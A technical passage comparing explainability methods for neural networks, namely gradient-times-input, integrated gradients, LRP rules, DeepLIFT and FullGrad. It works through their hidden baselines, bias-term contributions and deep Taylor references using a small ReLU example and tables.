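With $m = 1$, the only point is $x$ itself, and with $x' = 0$, the formula becomes $x_i$ times the gradient at $x$. Cui and Fan conclude that gradient-times-input is integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline and a single step.

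The algebra is right, and it does single out zero. One step from any other baseline gives $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the slope, which matches gradient-times-input only if $x'_i = 0$ or the slope is zero. But a single step can be a very rough approximation. In the running example, the scores move towards those of integrated gradients as the number of steps grows:

| Steps from the zero baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
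|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient-times-input) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 4.68 | 0.34 | 5.02 |
| Exact integral | 14/3 | 1/3 | 5 |

The second step makes no difference here, because $h_1$ is still on halfway to the origin. A user who took the agreement between the one-step and two-step results as a sign that the approximation had converged would be wrong.

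The argument also depends on where the single step takes its gradient. Cui and Fan point out that if the sum runs from $k = 0$ to $m - 1$, one step from a zero baseline gives the Taylor term around zero. For the flat function at $x = 2$, taking the gradient at the input gives 0 and taking it at zero gives 2, though both are one-step approximations to an integral equal to 1. Gradient-times-input therefore shares its two endpoints with integrated gradients but lacks completeness, which is the main reason to use integrated gradients.

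Cui and Fan draw two consequences from accepting the zero baseline, one of which concerns what the scores explain. When they gave a completely black image to DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs, it still produced bounding boxes and class scores. A comparison with a black image can only explain how the output for the photograph differs from that output. LRP is meant to divide up the whole of $f(x)$, but under the zero reading the scores should add up to this difference instead.

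The view also has a consequence for methods that multiply gradients by activations in the middle of a network. Cui and Fan discuss ODAM, which explains object detectors by doing this with feature maps from an early part of the network. If ODAM has a hidden baseline, it is a feature map of zeros, and they see no way to identify a unique input image that would produce it. A zero baseline therefore has to be specified for a particular layer, since a zero in one layer need not correspond to a zero in another.

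### DeepLIFT with all references at zero

The same difficulty arises inside LRP, because its rule applies to every neuron in the network and not just to the inputs. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT also uses a modified gradient. In place of LRP's ratio $g(z)/z$, it has

$$\frac{g(z) - g(\bar z)}{z - \bar z},$$

where $\bar z$ is the neuron's total on the baseline input. If $\bar z$ and $g(\bar z)$ are both zero, the two ratios are the same. If this holds for every neuron and the baseline values of the inputs are zero too, LRP and DeepLIFT give the same scores.

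A zero input produces these references if the network has no bias terms and $g(0) = 0$, but may not otherwise. Under those conditions, the totals in the first layer are zero, so its outputs are zero, and the same follows for each later layer in turn. This is the second half of Proposition 3 in Ancona and colleagues. Shrikumar and colleagues had already mentioned that the references are zero when the bias terms and the reference inputs are all zero. They added that biases are often non-zero in practice, and said this was why DeepLIFT did better than gradient-times-input in their tests. In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues made the related complaint that gradient-times-input can put misleading importance on bias terms.

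Lundberg and Lee (2017) leave out this condition in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, which introduced the widely used SHAP method. They state that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons fixed to zero, and infer that LRP represents an absent feature by an input value of 0. This step from a statement about every neuron to one about the input is safe only if a zero input produces zero activations in every neuron.

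In the running example it does not. A zero input gives $h_1$ a total of −1. Running that input through the network, DeepLIFT finds that the total of $h_1$ rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while its output rises by 2, from 0 to 2. It therefore uses the ratio 2/3. The total and output of $h_2$ both rise from 0 to 1, so its ratio is 1. The scores are

$$2\left(2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 1\right) = \tfrac{14}{3}, \qquad 1\left(2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} - 1\right) = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

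which are also the scores of integrated gradients from zero, and which add up to 5.

DeepLIFT gives the LRP-0 scores of $(6, 1)$ only if we set the reference total of $h_1$ to 0 by hand instead of computing it from the network. The ratio then becomes 1. But no input has these references, because the total of $h_1$ is −1 when both inputs are zero. The input contributions also no longer add up to the change in the total of $h_1$, since they sum to 3 while the total rises by 2. The difference is the bias term, which DeepLIFT normally cancels.

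This also matters for the framework of Lundberg and Lee, in which an explanation is a constant plus one score for each feature present. For DeepLIFT, the constant is the output at the reference input. If LRP's reference input is zero, the constant in the running example is $f(0) = 0$, and the explanation adds up to 7, although the network's output is 5. A constant of −2 would make the sum correct, but the network doesn't output −2 for any input.

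LRP-0 and DeepLIFT from a zero input can disagree even when every neuron outputs zero for that input. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025), which is about networks that correct errors in quantum computers, gives the equivalence for ReLU networks with "semi-negative bias constraints". If that means biases of zero or less, every ReLU outputs zero when the input is zero. But the running example has biases of −1 and 0, and the two methods still disagree, because the ratio depends on both the total before the ReLU and the output after it. The running example also meets the two conditions Koenen and Wright mention when summarising the result from Ancona and colleagues, which are a zero baseline and activation functions with $g(0) = 0$.

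### When the comparison is exact

For one class of networks, the zero reading needs no approximation and no adjustment by hand. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, prove it for functions that are positively homogeneous of degree $k \geq 1$, meaning that $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ for every $\alpha > 0$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x_i$ gives

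$$\alpha\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha^k\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha^{k-1}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The gradient anywhere on the line from the origin to $x$ is therefore a known multiple of the gradient at $x$. Substituting it into integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives

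$$A_i = x_i \int_0^1 \alpha^{k-1}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)\, d\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\; x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The gradient may not exist at the origin, so Hesse and colleagues start the integral at a small positive number and let that number go to zero, which doesn't affect the result.

When the degree $k$ is 1, gradient-times-input equals integrated gradients from zero for every feature. For higher degrees, gradient-times-input is too large by a factor of $k$. For example, the function $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ has degree 2 and equals 6 at $(3, 2)$. Gradient-times-input gives each feature a score of 6, for a sum of 12, while integrated gradients gives each a score of 3.

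A ReLU network without bias terms has degree 1, whatever its depth. Doubling the input doubles every total in the first layer, which doubles the output of each ReLU, and the same happens in every later layer. Hesse and colleagues note that max pooling, average pooling and skip connections also preserve the property. Integrated gradients usually takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations, which is a lot for anyone who wants to use attributions during training. Hesse and colleagues removed the bias terms from a network so that they could get the same scores from a single backward pass.

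Ancona and colleagues had proved the match with integrated gradients only for linear models, and this narrower condition is still repeated. Sarpong and Commey write that gradient-times-input satisfies completeness only when the model is linear. The running example without its bias term is a counterexample. It is nonlinear because $h_2$ switches off when $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$, but at $(2, 1)$ its scores $(6, 1)$ sum to 7, which equals its output of 7 there minus its output of 0 at zero.

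The survey also lists the absence of bias terms among the conditions for LRP-epsilon to reduce to gradient-times-input. That reduction survives bias terms, provided the denominators include them. What bias terms put at risk is the match between either method and a comparison with a zero input. Changing the bias term of $h_1$ in the running example shows how:

| Bias term of $h_1$ | Gradient-times-input and LRP-0 | Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT from zero | $f(x) - f(0)$ |
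|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (6, 1) | (14/3, 1/3) | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| 0 | (6, 1) | (6, 1) | 7 − 0 = 7 |
| 1 | (6, 1) | (6, 1) | 9 − 2 = 7 |

Gradient-times-input gives the same scores in all three networks, because the networks have the same weights and the same neurons are active at $(2, 1)$. But the difference between the output at $(2, 1)$ and the output at a zero input varies across the networks, so the scores can't measure that difference in general.

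Neither Hesse and colleagues' proof nor Proposition 3 covers the last row. The network has a bias term, and a zero input gives $h_1$ an output of 1, so the reference activations aren't all zero. The methods still agree because $h_1$ stays on along the whole line from the origin to the input and the slope never changes. Having no bias terms is therefore sufficient for the exact comparison but not necessary. A constant gradient along that line is also sufficient, and using a ReLU network without bias terms is one way to guarantee it.

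Outside ReLU networks, LRP can measure the difference from a zero input when gradient-times-input does not. One example is a single tanh neuron without a bias term, $f(x) = \tanh(x)$, at $x = 2$. LRP-0, DeepLIFT from zero and integrated gradients from zero all give 0.96, which is the full difference between the outputs at $x = 2$ and $x = 0$. Gradient-times-input gives 0.14, far below that difference, because tanh is nearly flat at 2.

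One check is to run the network on the zero input and compare $f(x) - f(0)$ with the sum of the scores. These can differ in trained networks with bias terms, in which case the scores are not an exact comparison with zero. Even when they match, the individual scores may still be wrong. For $f(x) = \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 2)$, gradient-times-input gives $(2, -2)$ and integrated gradients from zero gives $(1, -1)$. Both sets of scores sum to the true difference of 0, but the gradient-times-input scores are twice as large.

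## The view that the scores describe the local linear piece and leave the rest to the biases

When a ReLU network has bias terms, its gradient-times-input scores need not add up to $f(x) - f(0)$. They do always add up to another quantity, which anyone can compute without a second input. Around almost every input $x$, the network is exactly a linear function plus a constant. On this view, each score is one feature's term in the linear function, and the constant belongs to the bias terms:

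$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} + B(x), \qquad B(x) = \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial b_k}.$$

The second sum runs over all the bias terms in the network, and $B(x)$ is their combined share of the output. In the running example at $(2, 1)$, the bias term of $h_1$ is −1 and the derivative of the output with respect to it is 2, so $B(x) = -2$. Adding this share to the scores of 6 and 1 gives the output of 5.

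### Two proofs of the decomposition

In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) start with a ReLU network without bias terms, for which $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$. Scaling the input by $1 + \epsilon$, for a very small $\epsilon$, therefore raises the output by $\epsilon f(x)$. Because the network is linear near $x$, this increase also equals $\epsilon \sum_i x_i\, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, so $f(x)$ is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores.

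To include bias terms, they treat each one as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, as Kindermans and colleagues had done. The enlarged network has no bias terms, so the first result applies to it. By the chain rule, each extra input contributes $b_k\, \partial f/\partial b_k$, and these add up to $B(x)$.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, prove the same formula differently. They hold $x$ fixed, let a second input $y$ vary, and multiply every bias term by $\|y\|/\|x\|$. The modified network is homogeneous in $y$ and matches the original at $y = x$. Its gradient at that point is the ordinary gradient plus $B(x)\,x/\|x\|^2$, and the dot product of this gradient with $x$ gives the two parts of the decomposition. Their proof also covers skip connections, pooling and batch normalization, which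 subtracts a stored average from each activation. These averages count as bias terms.

LRP-0 splits the output in the same way, because its scores match those of gradient-times-input for the bias terms as well as the inputs. The −2 that LRP-0 assigned to the bias term of $h_1$ is therefore all of $B(x)$.

### Constant within a region, with jumps between regions

A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which the same neurons are active. Within a region every ReLU has a fixed slope, which fixes the gradient and the derivative with respect to each bias term. $B(x)$ is therefore constant there. The running example has four regions, and this table takes one input from each:

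| Input | Active neurons | Scores | Sum of scores | $B(x)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | (6, 1) | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| (1, 2) | $h_1$ | (2, 4) | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| (0.5, 0.2) | $h_2$ | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| (0.2, 0.5) | none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since $f(0) = 0$, the last column is also the difference from a zero input. The scores add up to this difference only in the regions where $h_1$ is off. In every region, they add up to $f(x) - B(x)$.

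$B(x)$ is the value the local linear function would take if extended to zero, while $f(0)$ is the network's actual output there. At $(2, 1)$ they differ by 2, which is an error if the scores are read as a comparison with zero, but not if they are read as a description of the local linear piece.

The input scores and the bias contribution $B(x)$ add up exactly to the output, but the split between them can change abruptly. The output is 0.21 at both $(0.6, 0.39)$ and $(0.6, 0.41)$. At the first point, the neuron $h_1$ is off, the scores are $(0.6, -0.39)$ and $B(x)$ is 0. At the second, $h_1$ is on, the scores are $(1.8, 0.41)$ and $B(x)$ is −2.

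Shrikumar and colleagues criticised gradient-times-input in 2017 with a similar example, a single ReLU with a bias term of −10. Just below $x = 10$, the input and the bias term both score zero. Just above it, the input scores slightly more than 10 and the bias term scores −10, although the output is only slightly above zero. The local reading is correct on both sides, but someone who wants to know how much the input matters gets very different answers for nearly identical inputs.

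### Why input scores alone are not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove a limit on what any set of input scores can do. They consider functions that equal $w_r \cdot x + b_r$ on each of several open connected regions $U_r$, and a map $S(x)$ with one number for each of the $D$ input features. They define two conditions:

- Weak dependence: within a region $U_r$, the map $S(x)$ does not change with $x$ and depends only on $w_r$ and $b_r$.
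- Completeness: there is a function $\phi$ such that $\phi(S(x), x) = f(x)$ for all $f$ and $x$, and $\phi$ is not constant in $S(x)$.

This version of completeness is looser than the usual one, because it allows any formula for recovering the output and not just a sum.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map can satisfy both conditions in general. A linear function with a constant has $D + 1$ parameters and the map has only $D$ numbers, so two different functions on the same region must share a map. Completeness would then force the two functions to agree at every point of the region and so be identical. This counting argument requires the map to vary continuously with the parameters, a condition that the proof omits. Without continuity, a contrived rule could combine the digits of two parameters into one number, so different functions would not have to share a map.

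The earlier variants of the running example differ only in the bias term of $h_1$. They have the same scores at $(2, 1)$ but different outputs, so no formula can recover the output from the scores and the input.

A second version of the theorem allows a baseline and shows that $f(x) - f(x')$ also cannot, in general, be recovered from the maps for both inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret list two exceptions, networks without bias terms and cases where the input and the baseline lie on the same linear piece.

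The plain gradient satisfies weak dependence. Gradient-times-input satisfies neither condition, because its scores also change with $x$ inside a region. Integrated gradients is complete relative to a baseline, so it can't satisfy weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function where integrated gradients ranks two features differently at different points in one region. Their function has jumps, which a ReLU network can't produce, but the running example behaves similarly. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $x_2$ a score of 1/3 at $(2, 1)$ and −1/6 at $(1, 0.5)$. Both inputs lie in the same region, where raising $x_2$ always raises the output.

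A negative score is reasonable for a comparison with zero, though Srinivas and Fleuret call such results counter-intuitive. For the first two-thirds of the line from zero to $(1, 0.5)$, $h_1$ is off and raising $x_2$ lowers the output. The theorem shows that users can't have both properties, but it is no reason to prefer one over the other.

### Full-gradients and FullGrad maps

Srinivas and Fleuret solve this with a full-gradient representation, which consists of the gradient and a separate contribution $b_k\, \partial f/\partial b_k$ for every bias term. In the running example at $(2, 1)$, the gradient is $(3, 1)$ and the bias contributions of $h_1$ and $h_2$ are $(-2, 0)$. All four numbers are constant within the region, and together with the input they recover the output exactly.

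For the earlier flat function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the method assigns the whole output of 1 to the output's bias term, as LRP-0 does. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer this to using a baseline, since the input's score would then depend on which baseline the user picks. Their answer accounts for the output but doesn't show that it would have been 0 if the input had been 0.

A large network has too many bias contributions to inspect one by one, so for image networks Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into a single heatmap called FullGrad. They take the absolute values of the gradient-times-input map and of each convolutional channel's bias map, rescale every map to lie between 0 and 1, enlarge the smaller ones to the size of the image, and add them together.

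These steps destroy the exact decomposition. In the running example, taking absolute values alone would turn $6 + 1 - 2 = 5$ into $6 + 1 + 2 = 9$. Rescaling removes the maps' relative sizes, and the bias terms of fully connected layers are left out because they have no position in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret call the heatmap approximate for these reasons, and the review by Wang and colleagues also separates the theory from the implementation.

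FullGrad still did well in tests. When Srinivas and Fleuret blacked out the pixels that each method ranked lowest in ImageNet photographs, FullGrad's choices changed the output least. When they removed the highest-ranked pixels from a smaller image dataset, CIFAR-100, and retrained the classifier, FullGrad's choices reduced accuracy most. But the best way to combine the maps depended on the task. In a test that turned a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels, keeping the signs raised FullGrad's average score from 8.3 to 12.9, though the results varied widely between images.

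Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, doubts that the bias terms explain this success. She compared bias maps with maps of each hidden layer's activations times their gradients in the image classifier VGG-16. The activation maps located the important parts of the image better in every layer. Combining the activation maps from just the top three layers beat her version of FullGrad, which combined bias maps by layer instead of by channel. She concluded that FullGrad works because it combines information from many layers, not because it decomposes the output exactly. The decomposition is still algebraically exact, but her result makes FullGrad's benchmark scores weak evidence for the local reading.

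### What the bias share depends on

$B(x)$ is constant in a purely linear model, but in a ReLU network it depends on the features. Each bias term contributes only if a path of active neurons connects it to the output, and the input determines which neurons are active. In the running example, $B(x)$ is −2 when $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 1 and 0 when it is lower, so we can tell from $B(x)$ alone which side of 1 the sum is on.

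Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, found that the information in the bias part $B(x)$ helps trained networks classify correctly. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, a network that used only the bias part of its local linear function still reached more than 30% accuracy on CIFAR-100. That dataset has 100 classes, so a bias part that was the same for every image would have scored about 1%. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes proposed an algorithm that distributes the bias part back to the inputs, layer by layer. If $B(x)$ contains some of the evidence for a class, gradient-times-input scores omit part of the features' effect on the output.

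The bias share can also be large. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that the stored averages in batch normalization often outweigh the ordinary bias terms. Grabska-Barwińska examined a photograph of a gazelle in ResNet-50, a network with batch normalization, where the class score was 18.3. In many layers, the activation-times-gradient scores had a negative sum, so the bias terms above those layers must have contributed more than the entire class score. (Removing the bias terms makes the share zero, as Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, did for networks that remove noise from images.)

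Etmann and colleagues compared the gradient-times-input part of the gap between the predicted class's score and its closest competitor's with the whole gap. In their least robust ImageNet model, the median size of that part was about 40% of the median gap. It rose to nearly 100% as they trained models to be harder to fool with small changes to the image. (The paper's text gives these figures for the handwritten digits of MNIST, but the plot's caption shows that they are for ImageNet.) On MNIST the ratio started close to 100% and fell below 50% in the most robust models. The share left to the bias terms therefore depends on the network and its training.

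The local function can still be informative outside its own linear region. Etmann and colleagues used it to estimate how far each image was from the nearest change of class. The linear region usually ends before that point, yet the estimates correlated strongly with the distances that an attack algorithm found. This supports using the local function with its constant included, but it doesn't validate the individual scores as contributions.

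### Other activation functions

Srinivas and Fleuret extend the decomposition to smooth activation functions by replacing each one with its tangent, $g(z) = g'(z)\,z + b_g$, and treating $b_g$ as an implicit bias. For the earlier tanh neuron at 2, the implicit bias is the 0.82 of the output that gradient-times-input doesn't attribute to the input. The sum is exact only because the implicit bias is defined as whatever remains after the gradient term. The implicit bias also varies continuously with the input and isn't constant in any region.

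LRP-0 leaves no such remainder for the tanh neuron, so the local reading still describes gradient-times-input but no longer LRP. *LibraGrad* (2024) calls a function "FullGrad-complete" if its input and bias contributions add up to its output, and finds that classical networks have this property but some transformer layers do not.

### Whether the local reading avoids a baseline

Higgs and colleagues reject the idea that gradient-times-input has no baseline. They argue that every decomposition of a prediction is relative to a reference, and that only the plain gradient is "genuinely baseline-free" because it describes sensitivity and doesn't divide up the prediction.

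The local reading has no baseline if a baseline means a second input whose output enters the comparison. Neither the gradient nor $B(x)$ requires running the network at zero, and the scores don't add up to a difference from $f(0)$. But zero still affects how the formula divides a linear function into feature terms and a constant. For example, $3x_1 + x_2 - 2$ can also be written as $3(x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) + 2$. At $(2, 1)$, the first form gives the features 6 and 1 and leaves a constant of -2, while the second gives them 3 and 0 and leaves a constant of 2. The gradient is $(3, 1)$ in both cases. Gradient-times-input corresponds to the first form because it measures each feature from zero.

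Higgs and colleagues are therefore right that the scores depend on a reference point, but their description of the scores as a difference between two predictions is only approximate when $B(x)$ and $f(0)$ differ. A user can avoid the reference point by reporting the gradient alone. Shrikumar and colleagues consider the lack of a reference a limitation, because the gradient describes the network's behaviour only at the given input.

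## The view that relevance propagation sets a reference for each neuron

The local reading fits LRP-0, but LRP's developers prefer other rules for most layers of a deep network. Their theory of LRP rules gives each neuron its own reference rather than using a baseline input, and the position of each reference depends on the rule. On this view, LRP need not compare the actual input with any other single input.

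### Deep Taylor decomposition

*Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) begins with an ordinary Taylor expansion of the whole network around a root point, an input $\tilde x$ near $x$ for which the output is zero. Each feature's score is its gradient at $\tilde x$ times $x_i - \tilde x_i$. For a photograph of a building, a good root point would be the same photograph with only the building blurred out.

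Searching for such root points in a deep network is slow and can get stuck. Samek, Arras and colleagues add in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that most reachable root points don't resemble real data, and that the gradients of deep networks are noisy.

Deep Taylor decomposition replaces this one expansion with a small expansion for each neuron. Suppose LRP has already given neuron $j$ the relevance $R_j$. The method treats this relevance as the neuron's output times a constant $c_j$:

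$$R_j = c_j \max\Big(0,\; \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big).$$

Where the neuron is active, this function is linear, so an expansion around a reference $\tilde x^{(j)}$ has no higher-order terms:

$$R_j = c_j \tilde z_j + \sum_i c_j w_{ij}\big(x_i - \tilde x_i^{(j)}\big).$$

Here $\tilde z_j$ is the neuron's total at the reference. Each term of the sum is the share of its relevance that neuron $j$ passes down to neuron $i$. If the reference is a root point of the neuron, $\tilde z_j = 0$ and the shares add up to $R_j$. The method then repeats this for the next layer down.

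Even a single neuron has many root points. For $h_1$ in the running example, every point with $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ is one. Montavon and colleagues pick one by starting at $x$ and moving in a chosen direction $v^{(j)}$ until the neuron's total reaches zero. The share of neuron $i$ is then

$$\frac{v_i^{(j)} w_{ij}}{\sum_k v_k^{(j)} w_{kj}}\; R_j,$$

so choosing a direction amounts to choosing a propagation rule.

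### The bias term and the reference of the basic rule

The simplest choice is $v = x$, which moves the input straight towards zero. The formula becomes the basic LRP rule with the bias terms left out of the denominators, and the root point is

$$\tilde x^{(j)} = -\frac{b_j}{\sum_i x_i w_{ij}}\; x.$$

In the running example at $(2, 1)$, the weighted inputs of $h_1$ sum to 3 and its bias term is −1, so its root point is a third of the input, $(2/3, 1/3)$. The neuron $h_2$ has no bias term, so its root point is $(0, 0)$. This version of the rule gave the earlier scores of $(14/3, 1/3)$, or about $(4.67, 0.33)$.

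When the denominators include the bias terms, as in the proofs of equivalence and in current software, the share becomes $x_i w_{ij} R_j / z_j$. This equals $c_j w_{ij}(x_i - 0)$, so every neuron's reference is the zero vector and the scores are $(6, 1)$. Zero is not a usable root point for $h_1$, because the neuron is off there and its slope is 0, whereas the rule uses the slope on the active side. The term $c_j \tilde z_j$ is then $2 \cdot (-1) = -2$, which is the relevance that LRP-0 gives to the bias term.

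LRP's developers accept a zero reference for LRP-0. Samek and colleagues derive LRP-epsilon from the reference $\delta x$, where $\delta = \epsilon/(z_j + \epsilon)$ for an active neuron, and get LRP-0 by letting $\delta$ go to zero. They attribute the noise in LRP-0 maps to the zero reference's distance from the data, and advise reserving LRP-0 for simple functions such as the top layers of an image network.

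The derivation assumes that the reference lies where the neuron is active, which can fail when the bias is negative. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the reference for $h_1$ is about $(0.01, 0.005)$, where $h_1$ is inactive.

### Why the scores match integrated gradients here

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline also gives the scores $(14/3, 1/3)$, although $h_1$ and $h_2$ have different references. Along the line from zero to $(2, 1)$, $h_1$ is off for the first third and on for the rest. Integrated gradients therefore counts the slope of $h_1$ only over the last two-thirds of the line, which is the part between the neuron's root point and the input.

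The same argument works for any ReLU network with one hidden layer, no positive bias terms in that layer and no bias term at the output. Each neuron that is active at $x$ switches on once along the line from zero to $x$, at its root point, and the other neurons stay off. In these networks, giving each neuron its own reference produces the same scores as using a single zero baseline, so the two descriptions don't conflict.

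The match fails when a bias term is positive. If $h_1$ has a bias term of 1, the total for $h_1$ never reaches zero between the origin and $(2, 1)$, and the formula puts the root point at $(-2/3, -1/3)$. The scores become $(22/3, 5/3)$, while integrated gradients from zero gives $(6, 1)$. Montavon and colleagues therefore require bias terms of zero or less. When they apply their method to existing image networks, they treat positive bias terms as extra neurons that can receive relevance.

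A second hidden layer can also break it. Suppose the output passes through another ReLU with a bias of −2, so that $f = \max(0, 2h_1 + h_2 - 2)$, which is 3 at $(2, 1)$. The rule without bias terms gives $(2.8, 0.2)$ and integrated gradients from zero gives about $(2.57, 0.43)$. Both sum to 3, but the extra neuron has its own reference at the hidden activations $(0.8, 0.4)$, and the line from a zero input to $(2, 1)$ doesn't pass through that point.

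### The gamma and alpha-beta rules

Other directions give rules whose references lie further from zero. Bach and colleagues had proposed the alpha-beta rule, which handles positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+ + b_j^+} - \beta\, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^- + b_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,$$

where the superscripts mark positive and negative parts. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions receive relevance. Montavon and colleagues derive this alpha-1-beta-0 rule for non-negative inputs by setting $v_i = x_i$ for positive weights and $v_i = 0$ for negative ones. The reference then keeps the inputs that work against the neuron and reduces the ones that support it.

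For $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ at $(2, 1)$, this means keeping $x_2$ at 1 and lowering $x_1$ until the neuron's output reaches zero, at $(1, 1)$. All the relevance of $h_2$ therefore goes to $x_1$. Both weights of $h_1$ are positive, so its root point stays at $(2/3, 1/3)$. The scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $11/3$ and $4/3$.

In 2019, Montavon, Binder and colleagues, in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, added LRP-gamma, which uses $v_i = x_i(1 + \gamma)$ for positive weights and $v_i = x_i$ for negative ones. The root point of $h_2$ is then

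$$\left(\frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma},\; \frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}\right).$$

As $\gamma$ grows from zero to infinity, this point moves from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, and the rule changes from the basic rule without bias terms to alpha-1-beta-0.

The table also includes a rule that Montavon and colleagues derive for inputs that can take any value. The rule uses the nearest root point, so $v_i = w_{ij}$, and divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights.

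| Rule | Reference of $h_1$ | Reference of $h_2$ | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0, bias terms in denominators | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (6, 1) | 7 |
| Basic rule without bias terms | (2/3, 1/3) | (0, 0) | (14/3, 1/3) | 5 |
| LRP-gamma, $\gamma = 1$, without bias terms | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 2/3) | (4, 1) | 5 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 | (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 1) | (11/3, 4/3) | 5 |
| Squared weights | (1, 0) | (3/2, 3/2) | (5/2, 5/2) | 5 |

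These references weaken the argument that gradient-times-input and relevance propagation have a hidden zero baseline because a feature with value zero always scores zero. Such a feature also scores zero under LRP-gamma and alpha-1-beta-0, whose references are not zero. Their search direction is proportional to $x_i$, so a feature that starts at zero stays there and equals its reference value. The squared-weights rule, however, gives both features a score of 2 at $(2, 0)$, although the second feature is zero.

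Bias terms also complicate the derivation of LRP-gamma. Samek and colleagues list the rule with bias terms in the denominators. Including these terms changes the scores for $\gamma = 1$ from $(4, 1)$ to about $(4.53, 1.27)$. It also moves the reference of $h_1$ to $(0.4, 0.2)$, where the neuron is off with a total of −0.4, so the reference is no longer a root point.

### The case for nearer references

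Samek and colleagues argue that a nearer reference puts a prediction in better context, because a distant one brings irrelevant differences into the explanation. The reference of $h_2$ is about 2.2 away from the input under the basic rule, 1.4 away under LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 1$, and 1 away under alpha-1-beta-0. But distance alone doesn't justify these rules, because the squared-weights rule uses the nearest root points and scores the two features equally.

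Montavon and colleagues also use the permitted range of the inputs to choose between rules. They trained a network to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit from 4 to 9. The squared-weights rule produced heatmaps that were blurred and poorly aligned with the digits. A rule that keeps the root points within the permitted pixel range produced heatmaps that were still blurred but well aligned. These rules all conserve relevance by construction, so the researchers couldn't choose between them by comparing sums and judged the heatmaps by eye.

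Montavon and colleagues' deep Taylor maps looked similar across larger image networks, while the best settings for the older LRP rules varied. For example, the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well for one network but gave maps that were too sparse for another. The older rules still produced sharper maps and assigned less relevance to irrelevant areas. Montavon and colleagues left the reason for this to future work.

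Samek and colleagues later compared LRP with gradient-times-input on a network that answers questions about images of simple objects. They used alpha-1-beta-0 for the image and LRP-epsilon for most of the part that reads the question. The LRP heatmaps concentrated on the objects, while gradient-times-input also highlighted the background. For questions about whether objects have the same shape, LRP ranked "shape" among the three most relevant words 5,534 times. Gradient-times-input most often picked "object", "the" and "thing" for these questions.

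These results suggest that the other rules can give more readable explanations than gradient-times-input. They don't establish that the Taylor derivation is the reason.

### Objections to the derivation

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, question whether the derivation justifies the rules. They point out that a first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the reference lies in the same linear region as the input. They prove that expanding one layer at a time doesn't relax this requirement, because the region where a root point may lie is never larger than the linear region of the remaining network.

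The usual formulas include no check that a root point meets this condition. Sixt and Landgraf tested it on a random, untrained network with three layers of ten neurons and bias terms of zero or less. They drew 1,000 inputs and compared the network's gradients at each input and at the root points. For LRP-gamma with $\gamma = 1$, the gradients matched for only 38.7% of the root points, and the other rules they tested also failed in some cases. This disproves any general guarantee, but because the network was untrained, the test doesn't measure how common the failures are in practice.

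Treating $c_j$ as a constant is a related weak point. In the two-layer version of the running example, the rule without bias terms gives $h_1$ a relevance of 2.4, which is 1.2 times its activation of 2. At the root point of $h_1$, the final ReLU is off and no relevance flows back, so the factor is 0. Samek and colleagues defend the approximation by noting that the factor depends on the lower-layer activations only through two nested sums, which dilute the effect of any one activation. That is a reason to expect small errors for small changes in a wide layer, but it doesn't cover a root point so far away that neurons in the layers above switch off.

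Sixt and Landgraf's best-known result concerns root points that stay fixed when the input changes slightly. If these also lie in the correct linear regions, then the full recursive decomposition of a ReLU network gives

$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde x_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

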